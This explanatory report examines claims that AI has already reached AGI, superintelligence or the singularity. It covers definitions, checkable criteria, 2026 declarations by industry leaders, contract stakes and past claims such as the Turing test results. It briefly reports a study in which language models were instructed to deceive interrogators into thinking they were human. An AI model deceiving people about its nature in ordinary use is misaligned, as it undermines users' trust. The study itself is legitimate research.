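# Has AI already passed a decisive threshold? How such claims are assessed

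## What does it mean to say that AI has already passed a threshold?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. For decades it was a research goal. Since 2023, and far more often in 2026, researchers and company heads have said that AI has already reached it. Others say that AI has passed a related threshold, such as superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) or the singularity (a period in which AI drives progress faster than people can follow or predict). In this report, a declaration is a public statement that AI has passed any of these thresholds.

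Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived" in September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Huang gave no definition, test or threshold. His statement may be true, but nobody can check it as it stands, because two people who agree on every fact about Astra could still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

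### What a checkable claim contains

Anyone who wants evidence to settle whether AI has passed a threshold has to specify the system, the property, the measure, the cut-off and the date.

Companies often have several systems in the news at once, so it matters which one the claim is about. Within days of Huang's post, OpenAI disclosed work on the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model stronger than Astra had produced the proof, and that Astra had then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society rightly does not count what several models can do together as something Astra can do. The system also includes the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the player must work out the goal of an unfamiliar environment without instructions,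 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

The property is what the system supposedly has, and people tend to confuse two properties, generality and level of intelligence. Musser separates them in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, noting that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Someone can date AGI to several years ago if they mean generality, but not if they mean superhuman ability across the board.

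A threshold claim also needs a measure, an observation that would show the property to be present. The AGI Society finds no generally accepted test for AGI, and the choice of test can decide the answer. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested one strong claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on capability levels, a psychological profile or the efficiency of learning new skills did not support it, and economic definitions gave no verdict for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person did the scoring, and the individual verdicts are out of date because the evidence is from 2024 and 2025. The useful result is that the same evidence produced different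 verdicts under different definitions.

The cut-off usually depends on small words that are easy to overlook. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, complained in January 2026 that people read "virtually all" and "cognitive tasks" in massively different ways. Aguilera Briones notes that even "better than the average human" leaves open which humans, at which tasks, and with what access and effort.

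The date of a threshold claim determines which version of the model is being judged. If the threshold is defined in economic terms, the date also determines which state of the world the model is compared with. Work that paid well in 2016 may pay nothing once software does it, so a share of "valuable work" means little until someone specifies the year in which the work had that value.

A claim can contain all five parts and still be about the wrong thing. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) reports that a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI set the threshold for AGI at a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. An accountant could check that, but profit is a poor measure of capability. A mediocre product might pass if its customers had no alternative, and an excellent one would fail if its maker gave it away. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that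 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at Astra's launch that AGI no longer triggers anything in the two companies' contract.

### Three kinds of threshold

Declarations also refer to different kinds of events. A capability milestone is a stated level of performance that an AI system reaches on tasks under known conditions. A change in the pace of AI research occurs when AI does so much of the work of producing better AI that progress speeds up. An impact milestone is a stated change in society, such as in output, wages or employment, that someone has measured and can attribute to AI.

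In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly separate three events that forecasts can refer to: when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when society begins to change measurably. (The study comes from the research organisation RAND; language models drafted most of its prose and staff checked it.) A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

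AI can reach one milestone without reaching the others. A model could match an educated adult on every test and still not speed up AI research, if laboratories lack chips for experiments. The lack of chips would be a bottleneck, a step that AI has not sped up and that limits the whole process. Research could also speed up greatly inside one company while the wider economy barely changed, because the company had not released the results or customers had not reorganised their work around them. When American factories took up electricity, two to four decades passed before productivity rose across manufacturing, which shows that a long gap is possible. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating that lag as a forecast, since software spreads over the internet and capable AI might help with its own adoption.

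The inference also fails in the other direction. AI that was superb at designing and running machine-learning experiments but mediocre at everything else could speed up AI research without being general. A dramatic advance in surveillance could permanently change politics without involving anything like a human mind.

Some people deliberately choose a milestone that combines different kinds of threshold. Cotra, who denied in January 2026 that AGI existed yet, proposed a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems that could keep their chips and power plants running and continue copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. Highly capable AI systems could still fall short of this standard if people had not given them control of the power plants. Cotra considers this an advantage, and expects AI companies and chip factories to automate quickly once they can. Anyone who expects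 a delay disagrees with Cotra about the future, which an argument over the word "AGI" might have hidden.

### The standard definitions

The most cited definition of AGI, from OpenAI's 2018 charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI has not kept to this definition. Its page *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "generally smarter than humans" instead, which drops the requirements of autonomy and economically valuable work. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 give AGI less weight altogether. Other companies define AGI differently. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) quotes Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman on matching human performance "at all tasks" and Google DeepMind on AI at least as capable as people at "most cognitive tasks". An AI that fails at a single task could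 still meet Google DeepMind's definition but not Microsoft's.

Researchers outside the product race have tended to define AGI by a system's cognitive abilities. An early definition, quoted in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), required a reasonable degree of self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown to the system when it was created. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), take the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult as the standard and split it into ten domains, such as reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% on their scale and GPT-5 scored 57%. They label their standard a pure capability milestone and add that their measure does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion.

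The term "transformative AI" focuses on AI's effects rather than on the machine itself. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, roughly defines it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed definition requires any one of three things: AI that can perform all the functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition; AI that can do the work behind most of the world's jobs or wages; or AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver. Karnofsky concedes that neither definition strictly implies the other. The rough definition is an impact milestone, while the condition about jobs and wages concerns what AI can do, so AI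 could meet that condition while every worker was still employed.

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) objected that authors were using "transformative" for almost anything, and proposed three levels of transformative AI. All three involve practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the knowledge and resources available.

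- Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and a broad rise in economic productivity is a key sign of it.
- Radically transformative AI changes the very measures of human progress and well-being, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

So their middle level is well below what Karnofsky means by the same term, and their top level corresponds to his rough definition. From here on, this report uses "transformative AI" in Karnofsky's larger sense. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also define every level by the *potential* for such change, so by their definition someone could call AI transformative before any such change had happened.

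The idea of the singularity goes back to an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design a better machine, which could in turn design a better one. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes the passage and calls the result a singularity, a point at which existing models of the world stop working and "a new reality rules". Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

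That date is precise, but the measure behind it is vague, because it does not specify whose models have to fail or how badly. Good's argument also has a gap, since a machine able to design a better one might need ten years and a new factory to do it. Recursive self-improvement, in the modern sense, means that AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. This is easier to observe because it comes in degrees. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider the longer forecasts if AI ever substantially automates more than half of AI research. They also caution that more automated effort does not guarantee faster progress.

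### How much work is "most" work?

The charter's phrase looks close to measurable, so it can be tried on a small, invented economy with two kinds of work. Desk work consists of 60 distinct tasks, takes 400 hours a week and pays $50 an hour. Hands-on work, such as nursing, building and cooking, consists of 40 tasks, takes 600 hours a week and pays $25 an hour. If an AI system outperforms people at every desk task and at no hands-on task, verdicts on whether it has passed the threshold can be calculated from these figures.

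| What one counts | Whole economy | AI's part | Share | "Most"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 | 60 | 60% | Yes |
| Hours | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | No |
| Wages | $35,000 | $20,000 | 57% | Yes |
| Wages, if AI costs more than the worker for 100 of the desk hours | $35,000 | $15,000 | 43% | No |
| Wages, if people spend one hour checking every four hours of AI work | $35,000 | $15,000 | 43% | No |
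| Wages, with both conditions | $35,000 | $11,250 | 32% | No |

The AI's skill is the same in every row. The count of tasks is the weakest measure because it depends on who drew up the list. If each hands-on task were split into two, the AI's share would fall from 60% to 43%.

Wages are a better guide to "economically valuable", and *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark that OpenAI built from real work tasks, uses them to choose which occupations to test. It covers the 44 mainly digital occupations that account for the most pay in nine sectors of the US economy, which together earn $3 trillion a year. That is a sensible way to choose test material, but a perfect score would apply only to the desk-work half of the example and leave the rest of the economy out of the fraction.

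In the example, with cost set aside, the verdict by wages changes from yes to no once people must spend more than one hour checking every eight hours of AI work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a reason to expect that checking will be a problem for longer and riskier jobs. Chat, images and short pieces of code spread first because a person can check them in seconds, but longer and riskier jobs are expensive to verify, so a gap can open between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check. A strict reader of the charter might give no credit for supervised work, and so put the AI's share at zero, on the ground that a system under constant checking is not "highly autonomous".

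Karnofsky's detailed definition closes most of these gaps. It covers the tasks that, in 2016, made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide "and/or" accounted for more than half of world wages, and it requires AI to do them unaided at a cost in the same range as a human worker's. Without a fixed year, automated work would lose its wages and drop out of the total, so AI could take over one occupation after another without ever reaching "most" of what remained valuable. The "and/or" is still ambiguous, since hours and wages give opposite answers in the example. But an AI that needs an hour of checking for every four hours of work is not unaided, so it doesn't meet the definition by either measure.

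### Declaring too early and recognising too late

Because the definitions are so loose, people can claim that AI has passed a threshold when it has not, or keep denying it after it has.

Premature declarations divert money and attention from present problems. They can also lead to bad law, with too much regulation or too little, depending on who uses them. Sarma and colleagues list the harms of too much: compliance costs that only large firms can bear, barriers to open-source development, and research that never gets started. Hanna and Bender, who regard AGI as a vague term that serves the people selling it, see the opposite danger, because promises of AGI helped to motivate limits on regulation, including a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025.

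The harms of recognizing a threshold too late are easier to picture. Companies release dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and governments improvise. Workers lose their jobs before the unemployment insurance and retraining that would have helped them are in place, because these take years of legislation to set up.

Let *p* be the probability that AI has passed the threshold, *E* the loss from preparing unnecessarily and *L* the loss that preparation would have prevented. Preparing is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *E*, which means when *p* is greater than *E* / (*E* + *L*). If the loss from being late is nine times the loss from being early, a probability just above 10% is enough. A government can therefore have good reason to act on a declaration it thinks is probably false.

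The weak point is *L*, because anyone who puts a large enough catastrophe there can justify almost any precaution. Sarma and colleagues raise this objection to such arguments themselves, and answer it by matching the trigger to the policy. Security measures should respond to demonstrated capability, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous from the day it exists. Help for displaced workers can wait for observed changes in jobs and wages, provided the means of delivering it are already in place.

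## Who says a threshold has been passed, and what do they claim?

In late September 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced that "AGI has been achieved internally", then took it back a few hours later. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2023) acknowledged that this may have been a joke. He was mainly responding to a serious declaration that two senior researchers had just defended at length.

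### Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: AI became general in 2023 or before

In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that ChatGPT, Claude and similar models had achieved "the most important parts" of AGI. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and Norvig directed research at Google before moving to Stanford.

Their argument starts with the limits of older AI. Deep Blue could only play chess, and even systems that handled several tasks could do only those their engineers had chosen. The language models of 2023 covered almost any topic, many kinds of task, dozens of languages, and images as well as text. They could also learn from a prompt, attempting a new task from a user's description or a few examples without further training. This ability matters most to the argument because it lets a model attempt anything that someone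 can describe.

The essay's checkable claim is that these models performed "competently at pretty much any information task" that people can do, that can be posed and answered in ordinary language, and whose results can be measured. To refute this, a critic would need many such tasks at which the models of 2023 were incompetent. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig supply some candidates themselves, admitting that the models made simple arithmetic mistakes and invented court cases. They regard these as flaws in a general system, and compare the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer although it was slow and unreliable. But they don't specify how well a model must perform to count as competent, so critics who list failures and defenders who list successes can both think they are right.

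The essay also says that general intelligence is a scorecard with many dimensions, and that it grows continuously. In its example, a test of five-digit arithmetic, scores jump suddenly as models get larger if only fully correct answers earn a mark, but rise gradually if the test gives partial credit and includes some easier sums. This fits poorly with a title announcing that AGI is "already here". Agüera y Arcas and Norvig can reply that the sharp break is in breadth, between systems confined to chosen tasks and systems open to any task, while skill at each task improves gradually. That reply is coherent, but it makes their claim much weaker than the title suggests, because a system can be general in this sense and bad at most of what it attempts.

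Agüera y Arcas still held this view in September 2026, when he told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He argues that predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that a machine that masters language gains a much wider ability. A comment in *Nature* in February 2026 also argued that existing models were generally intelligent.

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna devoted a podcast episode, *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023), to the essay and called it "a maze of hype and moving goalposts". In the essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had tried to anticipate objections by sorting them into two kinds. In their account, an empirical critic says that a method will not work, and is proved wrong if a system built that way passes a good test. A prescriptive critic says that a system must also have the right construction,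 such as explicit symbols and rules of logic, whatever it scores. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject that demand outright, arguing that anyone who finds a test insufficient should improve the test.

### Altman: the takeoff has started

*The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, June 2025) opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can escape. The metaphor suggests that the process is irreversible, but Altman claimed only that humanity was close to building superintelligence, not that it already existed.

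As evidence, Altman cited the hundreds of millions of people who relied on ChatGPT every day, AI agents that had begun to do real cognitive work, and scientists who reported becoming two or three times more productive. He gave most weight to the use of AI in AI research, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished from a system rewriting its own code without help.

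Some of the essay's predictions have dates, so they can be checked. Altman expected 2026 to bring systems that could work out novel insights, and it did. The Navier–Stokes proof by OpenAI's internal model is a clear example. He thought 2027 might bring robots that could do tasks in the real world, and he expected one person in 2030 to get strikingly more done than one person in 2020. The first two predictions are hedged with "likely" and "may", so neither could fail outright. Even if all three came true, that would not show that a takeoff had begun by June 2025, because steady progress without a takeoff could have produced the same results.

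Altman also predicts that the singularity will feel undramatic. People get used to each wonder and start asking for the next, and he writes that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". The fact that life still seems ordinary is therefore not evidence against him. A slowdown would be, since he says flatly that technological progress will keep accelerating, but he does not name a measure of that progress.

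### Brockman and Huang: the "AGI era"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made several statements of varying strength about AGI to reporters on 3 September 2026, the day the company released GPT-6 Astra. According to press accounts quoted by Siegler, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and suggested that people looking back in a couple of years would date its creation to "about this time", and perhaps to Astra. *Reaching AGI*, by the software developer Manton Reece (2026), quotes the strongest statement, which followed an invitation to readers to decide for themselves: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

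News coverage dropped Brockman's hedges the same day. Constantin's report was titled *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). A few days later, a Kagi News summary, *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026), presented his personal impression as a company claim that Astra had crossed the AGI threshold. It also added the demanding definition from OpenAI's charter, though Brockman had offered no definition.

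Brockman gives his fullest account in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that "we're into the AGI era now" and that the previous model, Astra or the next one was "going to cross most people's AGI threshold". By this account, the AGI era can begin before a model crosses that threshold. He also said that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

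The interview does contain something close to a criterion. The interviewer proposed that AGI should mean a system that keeps learning. Today's models mostly don't change after training, so they remember new things by writing notes and rereading them. Brockman answered that the mechanism is a detail, and that what matters is whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs. The disagreement is real, because someone can keep perfect notes and still never get better at the work, as an apprentice does. A test could give a model weeks of unfamiliar work and measure whether it improves.

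Brockman's main evidence was Astra's ability to operate a computer through the screen, as a person does. Earlier models needed a purpose-built connection to each program, and many programs offered no way to make one. He also mentioned Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, and said that some of the written guidance OpenAI had built up over the year to steer its models now made Astra perform worse, because the model found better approaches by itself.

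The education writer Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads "AGI era" as a claim about history. The first smartphone began the smartphone era without having every feature of later ones, and people could be sure of that only afterwards. This seems the fairest reading, and it shows how the claim could fail. If by 2028 or so hardly anyone dates AGI to the autumn of 2026, Brockman was wrong. But such a forecast is partly about how people will use the term "AGI", and OpenAI has a large influence on that.

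Jensen Huang's "AGI has arrived" followed four days after the launch and dropped every qualification.

### How outside experts responded to Astra

Most of the experts whom journalists asked were doubtful, though for different reasons. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He offered to eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such things may well exist, but Walsh is testing a stricter claim than Brockman's. One trivial failure would disprove the claim that Astra matches people at everything, but not the claim that it matches them at most tasks.

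Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised OpenAI's definitions. What counts as "economically valuable", for instance, depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She concluded that Astra had not achieved AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. She is right that no stable definition exists, but without one there is no basis for saying either that Astra is AGI or that it isn't.

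Other objections concerned the tests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, said that Astra had made meaningful progress towards generalisation, but that the foundation was not claiming Astra was AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, published in October, reports warnings from independent researchers and benchmark creators that the record scores relied on heavily tuned prompts. These warnings weaken the argument based on scores, but have less bearing on whether Astra can book a flight or fill in a spreadsheet, which customers can see for themselves.

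Two researchers who championed AGI long before companies took up the term were also unconvinced. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first half is an odd complaint, since a machine that can do whatever an accomplished scientist can, and faster, would meet several definitions of AGI. Joscha Bach objected on grounds of efficiency, saying that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet or use vast computing power on a simple question. This is a prescriptive criticism in Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's sense, unless Bach can point to tasks that such a system would do and Astra cannot.

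As the AGI Society notes, Gary Marcus answered Huang by referring to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had set down earlier, with success at eight or more counting as strong evidence of generality. This is more useful than an opinion because Marcus, a sceptic, said in advance what would change his mind, which few people on either side of the argument have done.

### Clark: the singularity has begun

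On 17 October 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience of economists and officials that "the singularity is here". He was giving a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Bangkok. The lecture, published in the newsletter issue *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), takes the idea of the singularity from Vinge and applies it to the pace of science and technology. In his introduction to the text, Clark is a little milder and writes of the singularity's "early stages".

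Clark's evidence came from several fields:

- AI had proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, often supplying the core insight.
- Biologists had used it to design viruses from scratch, and drugs designed largely by AI were in trials.
- AI systems were increasingly able to run laboratory equipment remotely.
- Anthropic's own researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

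All this is good evidence that AI can do research. But Clark's definition is about the speed of science as a whole, and he says only that people "should expect" it to accelerate in the coming years. The declaration that the singularity has begun therefore depends on a forecast. 2026 may look like the start of the acceleration if it comes, but otherwise Clark will have mistaken a remarkable year in which machines learned to do science for something larger.

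Clark differs most from Brockman in making a forecast that data can test. As a baseline, he said that for about half a century the number of researchers has grown rapidly while research productivity, roughly the number of discoveries per researcher, has fallen. A lasting rise in productivity would support his forecast, and a continued decline through the early 2030s would count heavily against it. The test would first need a rule for whether virtual scientists count as researchers. According to a profile of Clark, 字母榜's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), he told the audience that a billion of them might one day join the world's ten million or so human scientists. If they were counted, discoveries would have to rise about a hundredfold just to keep productivity level. Discoveries per human researcher, or per dollar spent, would be a fairer measure.

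Clark also gave a figure for the economy. *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), from the Chinese financial newswire 财联社, reports that an internal Anthropic model projects US output of $44 trillion by 2030, up from slightly more than $30 trillion now, if the technology keeps improving. Clark admitted that this sounded extraordinary. It implies growth of 9% to 10% a year for four years, though part of that might be inflation. With real growth of 2% and inflation of 2.5% a year, $30 trillion would become nearly $36 trillion without any help from AI, so the test needs a figure in constant prices.

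Output of $44 trillion in today's prices would be hard to explain without AI. A lower figure would be harder to interpret. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) cites an IMF staff note, according to which infrastructure and adoption will shape the gains, so science could accelerate while the economy lagged.

The newswire also describes the singularity as the point where AI's development outruns human control. Clark defines it differently, and in the same article he says that AI remains under human control and that only a few years are left to build safeguards. Someone who read only the headline could easily think he had said that AI was already out of human control.

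### The clause in the Microsoft contract

For several years, the term "AGI" had a legal meaning with financial consequences. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and its licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI's board had the right to decide when the company had reached it. This was meant to keep the most powerful systems under the control of OpenAI's non-profit mission, but it also meant that OpenAI could declare AGI and deny its largest investor everything it built afterwards.

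The leaked profit threshold of $100 billion made that power much harder to use. OpenAI was losing money, so it could not have met the threshold for years, however capable its next model was. This protected Microsoft against an early declaration.

While the clause excluding AGI from Microsoft's licence was in force, OpenAI could have a reason to stress its models' limits, where a company would normally promote its product. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later fell out with it, sued the company in February 2024 and asked a California court to rule that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside the licence. OpenAI replied that GPT-4 was not AGI.

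In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. A declaration could no longer end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products, which it kept until 2032. But a verified declaration would still have ended OpenAI's obligation to share its revenue with Microsoft. Press reports put that share at about 20%. At annual revenue of $50 billion, OpenAI would have saved up to $10 billion a year, and Microsoft would have lost the same amount.

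A further revision in 2026 removed the trigger, so OpenAI could say "AGI" without gaining financially under the contract or provoking its partner. The revision also removed the panel, the only body that would have had to examine the evidence and rule on Astra. When a reporter later asked at the Astra briefing whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

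### Does it matter who is speaking?

Siegler concludes cynically that once AGI had become a marketing term, OpenAI had nothing to lose by using it for marketing. He thinks the company was flippant, because the phrase would appear in every headline while nothing changed overnight, and that gap would feed a growing public backlash against AI. Information Age reports that Altman himself has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

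Hanna and Bender made a broader charge in 2025, arguing that the term "AGI" serves mainly to inspire awe, which attracts investment and public money and helps companies avoid hard questions. Their best example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed worries about the carbon AI already emits by saying that a future AGI would solve climate change.

The financial interests are large. Kagi News reports that OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock market flotation at $850 billion when Astra came out. Anthropic was planning its own listing when Clark spoke, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion according to 财联社. 字母榜 puts Clark's personal fortune at $15.5 billion. Huang's company sells the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, which took more than 100,000 of them.

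A person who profits from a claim can still be right, and the Navier–Stokes proof is no less valid because OpenAI wants to sell shares. But the fact that someone made a claim is weaker evidence for it when they profit from making it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI has passed some threshold. A disinterested expert would announce it 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, so an announcement should raise the reader's estimate to 69%. An executive with shares to sell might also announce it 90% of the time if it were true, but 60% of the time if it were false, so the same announcement should raise the estimate only to 27%.

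Sceptics' claims can be discounted for motive too, so motives can't settle whether AI has passed a threshold. Hanna and Bender end their article by recommending their own book against AI hype, and Goertzel and Bach have spent years promoting other ideas of what AGI should be. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suspect that some people who deny that AI is intelligent are really worried about its effect on their livelihoods.

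Clark acknowledges that he both narrates AI progress and helps cause it. That is a good reason to give his word alone little weight, but his owning shares doesn't weaken the proofs and drug trials he listed as evidence. Huang's post offers only his word, so after discounting for his financial interest, a reader has almost nothing left to assess.

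## How have earlier declarations held up?

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, wrote a lecture declaring that the world already contained "machines that think, that learn, and that create". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes it at length. They cited a handful of programs as evidence. One proved mathematical theorems, another learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and others played checkers or composed music. Simon, who gave the lecture, admitted that successful programs of this kind were "still very few".

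He then made four forecasts for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, if the rules let it compete. A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. Critics would accept music written by a computer as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

The chess forecast came true after forty years, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. AI has certainly met the forecast about theorems by now, with results such as the Navier–Stokes proof, but it did so decades late. The other two are hard to score, since someone determined to defend them could find an admiring critic, or describe almost any theory as a statement about a program.

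The declaration itself is even harder to assess. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, the mathematician Richard Bellman complained in 1958 that it was "irresponsible" to use words like "think" about machines without carefully stating what they meant. Huang's 2026 post also fails to define its terms carefully.

Simon went further in a 1965 book on automation, forecasting that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in an online list of AI forecasts, marks this forecast as wrong because no machine in 1985 could do the full range of human work. Simon stood by his four earlier forecasts, calling them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" in the emails of Rapaport and Simon (1998) and adding that he would make them again. His view is defensible only if we ignore the ten-year deadline he gave. Geoffrey Hinton's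 2016 forecast about radiologists was narrower but similarly hasty.

Simon and Newell were right that their programs worked and that such programs would improve. But they mistakenly treated playing a fair game of checkers as close to playing championship chess, and a few solved problems as representative of everything the mind does. Conversable Economist rightly adds that optimism in 1957 doesn't prove today's optimism wrong. Past false alarms are a reason to give little weight to an enthusiast's announcement, but they aren't evidence about what the latest system can do.

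### The Turing test in 2014

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

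In June 2014 the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that a program had passed the Turing test for the first time. The program, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa. At the Royal Society in London, 30 judges each tested five competing programs once, chatting with a program and a person at the same time on a split screen for five minutes. To pass, a program had to mislead judges in more than 30% of its tests. Eugene did so in 10 of 30, or 33%. If one more judge had caught it, it would have scored exactly 30% and failed.

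The organisers, Warwick and Shah (2015), explain in *Can machines think?* that they took the pass mark from Turing's 70% prediction. They also let judges mark a partner as "unsure", which counted as a failure to identify the machine.

In *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber objected that Turing's sentence was a forecast about a much easier contest than the test itself. A machine passes the test only if judges do no better than chance at identifying it, and these judges identified Eugene correctly about two-thirds of the time. They also had only five minutes for both conversations, which one judge estimated was enough for four or five exchanges with each partner. Murray Shanahan, quoted in Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, pointed out that PARRY, a 1972 program, had already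 met a 30% standard decades earlier by fooling 48% of psychiatrists into taking it for a patient with schizophrenia.

Eugene's persona as a foreign child also helped it, because judges forgive such a child for odd English and gaps in knowledge. But it soon failed on simple questions. In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked a public version how many legs a camel has, and it answered "Something between 2 and 4." One of its creators, Vladimir Veselov, agreed that there had been "No scientific breakthrough".

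Warwick and Shah have some support in Turing's other remarks. He once said that a machine would pass if it fooled "a considerable portion of a jury" of non-experts, which could mean less than half. But he didn't say how large that portion had to be, and the 30% came from his prediction about how far machines would have got by 2000.

### The Turing test in 2025

An experiment first reported in 2025 met the stricter standard. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) also had each interrogator chat with a person and a machine at once for up to five minutes. This time the interrogator had to choose which one was the human, so random guessing would pick the machine 50% of the time. The analysis covered 1,023 games played by 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants.

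The researchers told every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it useful facts such as recent news. They also told some models to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the experiment included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. A later round with 205 online participants ran for 15 minutes and used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

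| System | Persona? | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | Yes | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | No | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | not tested |

These figures also show how weak the 2014 pass mark of 30% was. GPT-4.5 without a persona would have passed, although interrogators identified it as the machine nearly two times in three. Even ELIZA reached 27% among the online participants.

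Jones and Bergen argue that the persona doesn't spoil the result, although many critics made that objection to Eugene. Their reasons are that every program needs instructions and that the machine had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. That seems right as far as passing goes. But the drop from 73% to 36% without the persona shows that GPT-4.5 could act like a convincing stranger but couldn't work out for itself what one would be like. The human participants might also have done better if told to play a slangy nineteen-year-old.

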